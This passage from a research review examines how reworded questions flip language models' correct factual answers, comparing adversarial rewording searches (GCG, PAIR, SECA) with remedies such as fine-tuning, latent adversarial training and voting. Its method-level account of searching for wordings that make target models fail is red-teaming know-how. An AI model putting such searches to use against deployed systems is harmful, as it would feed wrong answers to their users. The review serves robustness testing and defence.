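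Liang and colleagues found an even wider gap between GCG and SECA on multiple-choice questions without a document. On Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG succeeded on 0.6% of questions within 30 tries and SECA on 37%, but their version of GCG started from gibberish, which put it at a disadvantage.

### GPT-5-mini and other closed models

Sharma and colleagues tested five more models through their developers' or resellers' servers. AutoDAN and GCG need information that such servers don't supply, so only PAIR and a version of SECA that relies on the judge's scores could run. These tests therefore show how often model-written rewordings succeed, but don't compare them with word swaps. Each cell gives the rate for PAIR, then for SECA:

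| Target model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 15%, 25% | 22%, 24% | 42%, 70% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20%, 25% | 18%, 22% | 50%, 52% |
| GPT-5-chat | 21%, 16% | 24%, 10% | 46%, 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24%, 16% | 16%, 14% | 35%, 47% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12%, 51% | 18%, 40% | 42%, 57% |

On ANAH-v2, all five models answered every original question faithfully, so lucky guesses can't explain many of the failures. But some failures are debatable. On FailSafeQA, GPT-5-nano gave five names when asked to list all the subsidiaries of a bank holding company mentioned in a filing. When asked "what are its subsidiary companies?", it gave three, leaving out two that the holding company's bank had formed. The shorter answer is defensible because the rewording drops "all" and the three are the company's direct subsidiaries.

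The study had no control that repeated the original question. Sharma and colleagues say that every model always chose its most likely token, but the report of a rejected temperature setting suggests that OpenAI's interface may not have allowed this for the GPT-5 models. If so, some of those models' failures could be due to chance.

### Refusals and false documents

Many of the successful attacks led to a refusal or a hedge, which isn't a flip under the definition used here. On the open models, refusals and hedges made up 56% of SECA's successes, 44% of PAIR's and 40% of GCG's. On the closed models, where neither search was set up to produce the reply "Unable to answer", the share was about 23% for both methods.

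Leaving out these cases would lower the average success rate on the open models from about 34% to 15% for SECA, from 21% to 12% for PAIR and from 11% to 6% for GCG. The methods would rank in the same order, but SECA's lead over GCG would shrink from 24 points to 9.

Some of the refusals are also reasonable. MiniMax-M2.1 named the Yangsan Fault when asked for the initial suspected cause of the Pohang earthquake, but said it was unable to answer when asked for "the leading theory for what triggered" the earthquake. The rewording drops the reference to initial suspicions, and the passage mentions three competing explanations.

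Two people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. When the judge had called an answer unfaithful, one person agreed 75% of the time and the other 87%. If the judge's errors about faithfulness are independent of its errors about equivalence, between 61% and 78% of the reported successes are genuine.

FaithEval needs the most caution because its documents are false. One passage states that a facial tumor disease in Tasmanian devils is not infectious, when in fact it spreads through bites between the animals. MiniMax-M2.1 first repeated the passage's claim. After PAIR reworded the question, it answered that the disease is a transmissible cancer. This answer is true but contradicts the passage, so the judge counted it as a successful attack.

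A high rate on FaithEval therefore shows that rewording can make a model stop following its document, but not that the new answer is false. This matters most for GPT-5-mini, whose 70% on FaithEval is the highest rate of any closed model. Its rates were only 15% to 25% on the two sets with ordinary documents.

### Comparisons in which word changes did more damage

Dubrovsky and colleagues found the opposite order on 285 MMLU questions. When they required only that the target model fail, not that other models stay correct, word swaps lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B by 12 points, Llama-3.1-8B by 16 and Qwen2-7B by 22. An attack that misspells words lowered their accuracy by 12, 8 and 15 points, respectively. Model-written rewordings lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6 points, or by 10 after training.

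The comparison gave the word swaps an advantage, because their search could use the target model's probabilities after every edit and could change the instructions. The untrained rewriter had only five versions of each question to choose from, often nearly identical, and the chosen version had to avoid lowering the other models' scores. The two kinds of rewording also had different target models. It is unclear how many of the swaps kept the meaning. Those aimed at Qwen2-7B also lowered Mistral-7B's score by 8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 9, which would happen if the swaps damaged the questions.

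Romanou and colleagues also found that changing individual words lowered the accuracy of models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But model-written rewordings did little harm to most models and sometimes raised the scores of open ones. The documentation for *perturber*, a tool for altering questions, also warns that free paraphrasing can improve accuracy.

These findings are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues' rewriter had no feedback from the target model, so it mostly produced clear, standard English. With feedback, a rewriter can keep searching for less common wordings that make the model fail. Word changes often make a question worse even without feedback, and without a strict equivalence check, all the resulting errors are included in the measured effect of rewording.

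Rewording a question can also cause errors when a system has to find the documents it uses to answer. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested systems in which the model decides whether to search Wikipedia and what to search for. GPT-5-mini rewrote each question in five ways, such as making it informal or turning it into a command, and a program added spelling errors. The spelling errors were the most harmful. On questions that combine several facts, they lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6%.

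One misspelled question begins "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme", which even a person would struggle to understand. But rewrites by people lowered accuracy about as much as spelling errors did. With embedding-based search, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 59.2% on the originals, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% on the human rewrites. The figure for human rewrites probably covers fewer questions than the other two, since people rewrote only 100 per set. Rewriting also changed whether the system searched in up to 55% of cases. An error in such a system may therefore come from a missing or irrelevant document, whereas Sharma and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the document fixed.

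Changes made by a language model still need to be checked. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They used 36 rules that each pair a change to the input with an expected effect on the output, such as a paraphrase leaving the answer the same. The models' outputs violated the rules in 18% of tests on average. The researchers read 937 of these failures and found that only about 60% were genuine. False alarms also occurred when a language model had made the changes. The 18% isn't the rate at which rewording flips correct answers, because the tests cover several language tasks and don't require the first answer to be correct.

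### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would use the same questions for every method, all of which the target model answers correctly. It would also give each method the same number of distinct attempts, since GPT-5's flip rates in *Hallucination-R1* more than doubled between one attempt and five.

A fair comparison would also give each method the same feedback from the target model. Templates not adjusted to that model should be compared with a rewriter that hasn't seen its answers. If the model's probabilities are used to choose a paraphrase, they should also be available for choosing among templates or synonyms.

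A fair comparison would apply the same equivalence check to every method at the same stage, either during the search or only at the end. People who don't know which method produced a rewording would then judge the flips. Reporting both the share of rewordings that pass the check and the flip rate among those that pass would distinguish a method that finds wordings likely to flip the answer from one that rarely changes the question's meaning. None of these experiments meets all these conditions, so it remains unclear whether a model-written rewording is more likely to flip a correct answer than a template that keeps the meaning equally well.

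When the facts come from a database, templates suit tests that others will repeat for years or that measure the effect of a particular phrase. Name swaps are useful for testing whether a model knows that two names refer to the same thing. General synonym swaps are harder to recommend, because in the strictest comparison they seldom caused a failure without changing the question's meaning.

A tester who wants to estimate what ordinary users encounter can prompt a language model for natural rewordings without showing it the target's answers, and preferably add some written by people. *perturber* is a compromise between this and templates. It uses a language model to make one kind of change at a time, such as simpler words or a more formal tone. A search using model-written rewordings and a strict check is the best-supported way to find the worst failures, but the tester will have to read the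 failures before reporting a rate.

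## Which facts and models flip, and why

A model may keep some correct answers through dozens of rewordings but change others after the first. Flips seem most likely when the subject is obscure or the model only narrowly preferred the correct answer, but few studies sort their flips by these traits. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure something closely related, such as whether a model can produce a fact at all.

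### Obscure subjects

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the facts a model has stored from the facts it can produce when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed that text and asked for the club in two wordings and for the band in two others.

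The model answered each question q eight times, and its grade was

g(q) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. These leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored obscure facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Obscure facts are therefore usually stored but hard to recall, which is when a flip can happen.

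Many of these failures are not flips, however, because a model that names the club but not the band has failed a different question, not a rewording of the same one. Calderon and colleagues trace the failures to the obscurity of the fact and the direction of the question, and don't single out phrasing. The link with obscurity is also a correlation and may not be causal, since obscure facts may differ from famous ones in other ways.

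A subject's fame doesn't help every model equally. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared models on 600 subjects and measured each subject's popularity by its number of statements in the Wikidata database. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout barely changed. This comparison didn't involve rewording. PopQA includes both famous and obscure subjects, so it could be used to test directly whether fame affects flipping, but *Hallucination-R1* reports only overall flip rates for it.

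The kind of answer may matter too. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), the least stable answers were names of people or groups. For one small Llama model, 64.8% of the numerical-answer questions in either the most or least stable group were in the most stable one. But the study measured stability under changes in how tokens are picked, so it shows which answers are weakly held, not which ones a rewording would flip.

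### How sure the model was

At temperature 0, an answer flips when a wrong token becomes more probable than the correct one. If the correct option has a probability of 0.7 and the most probable wrong one has 0.2, a rewording has to shift the ratio between them by more than a factor of 3.5. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, the factor is 97. Answers with narrow leads should therefore flip more often, as long as rewording shifts the ratio by about the same factor for every question.

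But a low starting probability for the wrong letter protects a model less than it seems to. In tests by Liang and colleagues, SECA multiplied that probability most in the models where it started lowest. Part of this is arithmetic, because a probability of 0.2 can rise at most fivefold, while 0.0001 can rise ten thousandfold.

Testers who can't see a model's probabilities often measure its certainty by asking a question repeatedly and counting how often the answer is the same. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) examined what this measure misses, using 995 facts that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had gotten right 30 times out of 30. After the model saw a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International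 Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents named him.

Xu and colleagues propose judging an answer by how well the model handles related facts. If someone really knows who Viana is, the reasoning goes, they can also answer questions about his field and career. Their score for a fact with m related questions is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the related ones. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, and its shares on four related questions are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The score is 0.50, although the four shares average 0.68. A single related question that the model never gets right brings the score to zero.

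The researchers computed this score for 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. They then kept only the facts that a model had answered with perfect consistency, and exposed the models to a milder dose of misleading discussion by other agents. These are the falls in accuracy:

| Model | Facts with the highest 35% of scores | Facts with the lowest 35% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
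| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The score therefore separates firmer answers from more fragile ones among facts that all looked equally certain. This may be partly because it tracks popularity. When a language model rated the facts' popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 in the high-scoring group and 4 in the low-scoring group. The low-scoring facts were also rated as harder. Xu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of related knowledge from that of popularity, so the score predicts fragility but hasn't been shown to cause it.

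These tests added false or distracting material to the prompt rather than rewording the question, so a changed answer is not a flip. A model that defers to a unanimous group might still answer every rewording correctly. The tests do, however, show a limit of the re-asking control. Getting the same answer 30 times shows that sampling alone rarely changes it, but not that it will stay the same when the prompt changes in other ways. Rewording the same 2,000 questions could show whether a low score also predicts flips.

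### Recall and calculation

Liang and colleagues observe that SECA caused fewer failures in a few subjects that mostly test recall, naming machine learning, law, philosophy and chemistry. Their results by subject only partly support this. The figures below are averages over the seven target models, with one try per question and GPT-4.1 mini as the equivalence check.

| Subject | Failures on the original question | Failures on SECA's rewording |
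|---|---|---|
| US history | 2% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 26% |
| Computer science | 3% | 24% |
| Machine learning | 2% | 14% |
| Chemistry | 1% | 14% |
| Philosophy | 1% | 14% |
| Law | 1% | 10% |

Mathematics and computer science rank near the top, as expected, but history ranks above both. History questions in this set often include long descriptions, so the amount of text a model has to interpret may matter as much as whether it has to calculate. Chemistry, which Liang and colleagues count as recall, also involves a lot of calculation in most courses.

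Results also differ between models. GPT-4.1 nano failed on 52% of the reworded mathematics questions and Qwen-2.5-7B on 11%. Each subject has only about 22 questions on average, and every model answered the same ones, so averaging over models doesn't remove the effect of chance in which questions were included.

Calculation questions were also at a disadvantage because the models had to give the option letter first, which meant solving 24 = 2p without writing down any steps. A model that works through the problem before answering might do much better on reworded mathematics but improve less on a question about who held an office.

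### Size, generation and reasoning

Larger models store more facts, but Calderon and colleagues found that size alone doesn't necessarily make those facts easier to recall. In *Hallucination-R1*, the smaller rewriter, with 1.5 billion parameters and one attempt per question, flipped 29% to 32% of the correct answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the question set, but only 23% to 25% of those of Qwen2.5-32B. Most of this advantage disappeared against the 3-billion-parameter rewriter. DeepSeek-V3 judged equivalence in both tests. Size seems to protect against mediocre rewordings more than against good ones, although each model was tested on the questions it had answered correctly, so the sets differed.

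Newer models don't necessarily flip less often either. Qwen3-4B had about the same single-attempt flip rate as the older Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQuestions and TruthfulQA, and a higher one on PopQA.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps a model resist flips is mixed. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of V3, so the two are a natural pair to compare. Against the larger rewriter, their single-attempt flip rates differed by less than four percentage points on every question set. Against the smaller one, R1 flipped less often than V3 on SimpleQuestions (24% compared with 33%) but more often on PopQA (44% compared with 37%). GPT-5 flipped far less often than either, but it differs from them in too many ways to attribute this to reasoning.

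Calderon and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing the same models on the same questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't produce without it, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. Because a fact counts as known only when the model answers all four questions correctly, the model got the recovered facts right under both wordings. This is good evidence that reasoning improves recall, and it suggests that reasoning would prevent some flips. But both wordings were natural, and nobody had searched for wordings that make the model fail.

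None of the flip tests described here used a target model released in 2026. *Beyond Questions* includes GPT-5.4, but it measures how many facts the model gets right and doesn't reword anything. The flip rates of current leading models are unknown, and GPT-5's results are the closest available guide.

### Longer and more varied wording

Two studies seem to disagree about whether longer questions cause more failures. Liang and colleagues found that SECA's rewordings were longer than the original questions in most subjects, with history as the exception. The rewordings also had a higher type-token ratio (the number of different tokens divided by the total) in every subject but philosophy. Liang and colleagues conclude that wordy questions with varied vocabulary are more likely to make a model fail.

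In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu and colleagues found almost no such difference between rewordings that made Qwen2.5-3B fail on SimpleQuestions and rewordings that it answered correctly. The two groups overlapped heavily in word count and in the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, which is the largest number of steps from the main word to any other. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has a depth of 1 because both other words depend directly on "wrote", and nested clauses increase the depth.

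Both findings can be true because they compare different things. Suppose original questions average 8 words, harmless rewordings 15 and harmful ones 16. The harmful rewordings are twice as long as the originals, but their length hardly distinguishes them from the harmless ones. Rewriting made the questions longer, whether or not the model then failed.

This explanation is likely because SECA's instructions ask for a "linguistically rich" or "sophisticated" version, which would lengthen a question and vary its vocabulary before the target model had any influence. Liang and colleagues didn't compare the final rewordings with those the search rejected, so their analysis can't separate the traits that cause failures from those the rewriter tends to add anyway.

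Length may still have a small effect. Yu and colleagues compared each feature with its average over all rewordings and found that the harmful ones were slightly longer and somewhat more complex. They also used fewer nominalizations, such as "the birth of" in place of "was born", even though the rewriter's prompt recommended these as a way to confuse the model. These are correlations from one small model and one question set, and Yu and colleagues leave open which features of a wording make a model vulnerable. A direct test would compare flip rates between short and long rewordings of the same question.

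### Facts learned in too few phrasings

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested one explanation for why a model might have a fact but fail to produce it. To control everything the models read, they invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half.

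When the training data had one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Even a larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times failed. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Variety in wording was only part of the reason. Five biographies with different wording but the same order of facts gave 41%, while the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

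To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a fact from the model's internal numbers at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned the employer as what comes after a particular birth date, city, university and field of study, and a question that contains only the person's name lacks those cues. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifier identified the employer almost every time before any of the six facts appeared, so the model had attached the employer to the person's name.

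This is a causal test, because the models differed only in the texts they learned from. But it doesn't measure flips, because it tested whether a model could answer at all and used only one wording for each kind of question. The result plausibly extends to flips, since a model trained on two or three phrasings of a fact may be able to produce it for some questions and not others. That would also help explain why obscure facts are hard to recall, since fewer people have written about them.

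However, adding varied biographies for some people also raised accuracy on people who had only one biography. A model trained on much of the internet may therefore learn to attach facts to names in general, even for people who rarely appear in its training data.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A model may also learn to associate a sentence pattern with a kind of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

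To study this, they gave three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 further training on facts from Wikipedia, using a distinct sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then tested the models with the familiar pattern, with a paraphrase, and with the pattern that belonged to another kind of fact:

| Model size | Familiar pattern | Paraphrase | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 53% | 42% |
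| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

If the first two columns cover the same facts, paraphrasing lost at least 43%, 18% and 11% of the correct answers, from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but they did no better when the new pattern already pointed to another kind of answer. Replacing key words in the familiar pattern with their opposites had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 90% and 93%.

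Shaib and colleagues planted the association themselves, so the experiment shows that training can create this habit, but it exaggerates how much the habit would matter for ordinary questions. To avoid other clues, they used vague statements, such as that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. The pattern was the only clue that the answer should be a country, so relying on it was sensible, and a model that gave another true association when the pattern changed was arguably not wrong.

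The researchers looked for the same behavior in existing models, using tasks such as labeling the sentiment of a tweet. GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts with synonyms was 69% for patterns they classed as familiar and 36% for the rest. But they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already given the right answer with it, so the method itself produces some of the gap. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know what the model was trained on. They also didn't test reasoning models.

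The failures on "Which" questions that Ribeiro and colleagues largely removed by retraining their image model are closer to real flips.

### What changes inside the model

Yu and colleagues looked for the point inside Qwen2.5-3B at which a rewording changes the answer. The model processes text in 36 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Normally only the last layer's numbers go through the step that turns them into token probabilities. A method called the logit lens applies that step to earlier layers too, which gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped there. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

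Δ(ℓ) = log P(first token of the correct answer) − log P(first token of the wrong answer)

where the wrong answer is the one that the rewording produced. A positive value means that the layer favors the correct answer.

The paper includes three cases from its further analysis. In two, different rewordings of one question changed the answer from "Greek" to "film" and to "English". In the third, the answer changed from "Spanish" to "unknown", which is not a flip. The original and the rewording gave similar values in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the original moved toward the correct answer and the rewording toward the wrong one.

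The gap had to appear by the end because the researchers chose cases in which the model had given those two answers. Its late appearance is informative because it fits the idea that the model processed both questions in much the same way and then failed to select the right fact. But an early difference could have gone unnoticed, since the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, whose numbers the output step was not designed to decode. Yu and colleagues present the cases as a diagnosis, not as proof of a cause. A causal test would copy the late-layer numbers from the run on the original question into the run on the reworded one and check whether the correct answer returned.

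They also measured the distance between the original question and its rewording in the model's 18th layer, first for the questions alone and then with the model's answers attached. Attaching the answers usually increased the distance for harmful rewordings, but left it about the same or reduced it for harmless ones. This does little to explain why an answer flips, because attaching different answers, such as "Greek" and "film", would increase the distance between almost any two texts.

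## Making answers hold under rewording

Developers can reduce flips by training the model further or by changing how the software around it handles each question. Most tests of these remedies use rewordings that someone wrote in advance. These tests show whether a remedy helps with ordinary changes of wording, but someone could rerun a search such as SECA on the protected model and find wordings that still flip its answers.

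### Fine-tuning on reworded questions

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. If a model has seen a fact in too few phrasings, fine-tuning it on varied questions should help it produce the fact more reliably. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B. Their rewriter produced several versions of each SimpleQuestions training question, and they trained the model on the versions that passed the equivalence check, paired with the correct answers. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

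For the test, four rewriters each wrote eight versions of every question, and the equivalence check removed the bad ones. These are the results on SimpleQuestions, before and after fine-tuning:

| Rewriter used in the test | Right under every rewording | Right under at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% | 21.2% → 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 21.6% → 26.3% |
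| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% | 22.2% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% | 24.5% → 27.4% |

The first two columns move in opposite directions because the model's answers became more uniform. Suppose a model is asked which instrument a musician plays, in eight different wordings. Before training, it answers "guitar" three times, "piano" three times and "drums" twice, so if any of the three is correct, it is right at least once. If it answers "guitar" all eight times after training, it is right either every time or never.

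In the first row of the table, the share of questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong fell from 32% to 19%. The share it always got right rose by 10.9 points, and the share it always got wrong rose by 2.9. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became better at producing facts it already had, without learning many new ones. Among questions it answered correctly at least once, the share it answered correctly every time rose from 16% before training to 48% afterwards, so more than half still failed under some rewording.

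A model's answers would also become more consistent across rewordings if it merely settled on the most common answer for each type of question. Fine-tuning a second copy on the original questions alone could have ruled this out, but the researchers report no such control. The gains did carry over to PopQA, where the share of questions answered correctly under every rewording rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

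The model also improved on rewordings from the three rewriters whose output it hadn't been trained on, so the improvement wasn't limited to one rewriter's style. But Yu and colleagues didn't retrain their rewriter against the fine-tuned model, so they might have missed new weaknesses.

### RoParQ and training a model to restate the question

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to reword a question before answering it. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU, two other general-knowledge sets and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question once. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both rewordings eight times, with the options in a different order each time.

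Choi kept a question only if the model answered one or two of its three versions correctly all eight times. This left 3,134 general-knowledge questions, about a quarter of the pool, and 7,140 mathematics problems, about 39%. Selecting for inconsistency also favors rewordings that changed the question's meaning, and Choi describes no separate check that the versions meant the same thing.

The benchmark's measure of consistency is

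XParaCon = −log₂((1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three versions of question i. A score one point higher means that the average standard deviation is half as large. Like other consistency scores, it doesn't reward correct answers. Mistral-7B, for example, scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems (2.73 compared with 1.92), although it got only 34% of its answers right and Llama got 74%.

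During fine-tuning, the instructions told the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer. The table converts Choi's scores back into average standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Model | Subject | Accuracy | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
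| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but Llama became less accurate at mathematics. Llama's large gains in consistency are also partly due to the benchmark, which consists of questions on which the untrained Llama was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would probably have made it look more consistent on those questions.

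The fine-tuned models also got the longer instructions during the test, while the untrained models got ordinary ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instructions. Anyone could use these without training, though they make each answer longer. Choi tested only the two prepared rewordings of each question, written by the same two models that supplied the training rewordings.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

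In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) altered the model's internal representation of a request instead of writing difficult rewordings. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, adds a list of numbers, δ, to that representation after one of the model's layers. Training alternates between two loops.

In the inner loop, the model stays fixed while the program looks for the largest δ that barely changes how well the model predicts a good response:

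maximize ‖δ‖, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J is the loss, which is higher when the model gives the good response a lower probability, and ε is a small allowance. The outer loop holds δ fixed and trains the model to make the good response more probable despite the disturbance. Some training examples go through ordinary fine-tuning instead of the two loops.

Fu and Barez chose internal representations because the worst wording of a request is hard to find and differs from model to model. In a test of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, the paraphrase that drew the worst response from Llama-2-13B tended to lie farther from the original request in the model's internal representations, though the correlation between distance and loss of quality was modest (0.36). A program can adjust δ in tiny steps toward a particular internal distance, which is hard to do by rewording the request.

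However, δ may not correspond to any sentence, let alone one with the same meaning. The limit on J also makes the inner loop search for large but nearly harmless changes, whereas a search for flips looks for harmful ones.

The test used the same kind of material, 100 general requests with ten fixed paraphrases each. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with one from GPT-4, and the "worst win-rate" counts only the model's worst response to each request.

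| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added paraphrases | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44% | 1.77% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 1.64% | 1.59% |
| Llama-2-13B (40 requests) | 0.04% | 2.50% | 4.01% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning range from about half a point to four points, and adding written paraphrases did about as well on two of the three models. Llama-3-8B with the full method had a worst win-rate of 1.99% in the main comparison but 4.98% in a separate test of the method's components. That difference is larger than the gains on the two smaller models, so those gains may be noise.

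These figures measure the quality of chat responses, not how often rewording flips a correct factual answer. On TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, accuracy stayed at 32.4% for Llama-3-8B and rose from 33.9% to 34.4% for Mistral-7B. The method adds no overhead once training is over, but Fu and Barez did not search for new wordings that would make the trained models fail.

### Voting over several rewordings

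A system can also leave the model unchanged, reword each incoming question several times, and return the most common answer. With five rewordings, this takes five answers instead of one, plus the work of rewording. Here are two invented sets of answers to rewordings of "Where was Marie Curie born?":

| Rewording | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| 2 | Paris | Paris |
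| 3 | Warsaw | Paris |
| 4 | Kraków | Paris |
| 5 | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Result of the vote | Warsaw | Paris |

In the last column, voting makes the system wrong even if the model would have answered the user's own wording correctly.

If a model answers each rewording of a question correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five answers will be right 84% of the time. But real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model answers each rewording correctly 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, and always makes the same error on a given question. Its average is still 70%, but choosing the most common of five answers is right only 70.3% of the time, because the loss on the harder questions almost cancels the gain on the easier ones.

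Voting over more answers doesn't help if a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in this case, the chance of the correct answer winning the vote approaches zero as the number of answers grows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this kind of voting did harm on 57% of a set of 198 hard science problems for one small model and on 66% for another. Those votes used repeated answers to the same prompt. Rewording the prompt might make the errors more varied, but it can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

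The most direct evidence on factual questions comes from Faghih and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and found that a majority vote across reworded versions of each question left its score almost unchanged. Voting might help more when the user's own wording is unusually bad, since the other versions would then tend to be better.

In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question, then took a vote among a model's answers to them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 69% to 82% on medical questions, but fell from 80% to 78% on a general set and from 75% to 70% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The interpretations may not all have meant the same thing, because the aim was to explore different readings. Unclear replies counted as wrong, which explains some of the low scores for older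 models, such as 5% for Llama 2 on the medical questions.

A more elaborate vote can also weigh how the model reached each answer. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, scored each answer a by

V(a) = λ × similarity(a) + (1 − λ) × share of votes(a)

Here similarity is how closely the model's internal representations match across the responses that gave answer a, and λ sets its weight. On questions where the responses disagreed, a plain vote was 4 to 6 points more accurate than a single response, and adding similarity gained another 1 to 2 points. The gain over all questions would be smaller, because a vote changes nothing when all the responses agree. The researchers varied only the instructions about reasoning, not the question itself.

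### Using disagreement to decide when to look something up

*Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowen, an early system that treats disagreement between answers as a warning instead of taking a vote. ChatGPT first answers the question and then writes six rewordings. It answers each rewording in English and in Chinese, and a second model, Qwen-Max, also answers each one. Rowen computes the share of rewordings on which the English and Chinese answers agree, then adds a weighted share on which the two models agree. If the total falls below a threshold, Rowen searches the web and has ChatGPT correct its first answer. Otherwise it keeps the first answer.

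Comparing answers across languages and models is meant to catch errors that one model repeats under every English wording, but it can miss a misconception that both models repeat in both languages.

Rowen raised ChatGPT's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 47.9 to 59.3, and its accuracy on 500 yes-or-no questions from 61.4% to 75.6%. It looked things up for only 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 20% of the yes-or-no questions, but Ding and colleagues count six to eight model calls per question. Its error detection was far from reliable, at 59% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 73% on the yes-or-no questions. The tests used the benchmarks' original wording, so they don't measure how many flips Rowen prevents.

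### Rewriting the question into a safer form

In *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025) rewrite each question once before the target model sees it. They use a *bandit* algorithm, which learns by trying options and recording how well each one works, to choose among five styles: paraphrasing, simplifying, removing ambiguity, adding detail and explaining terms.

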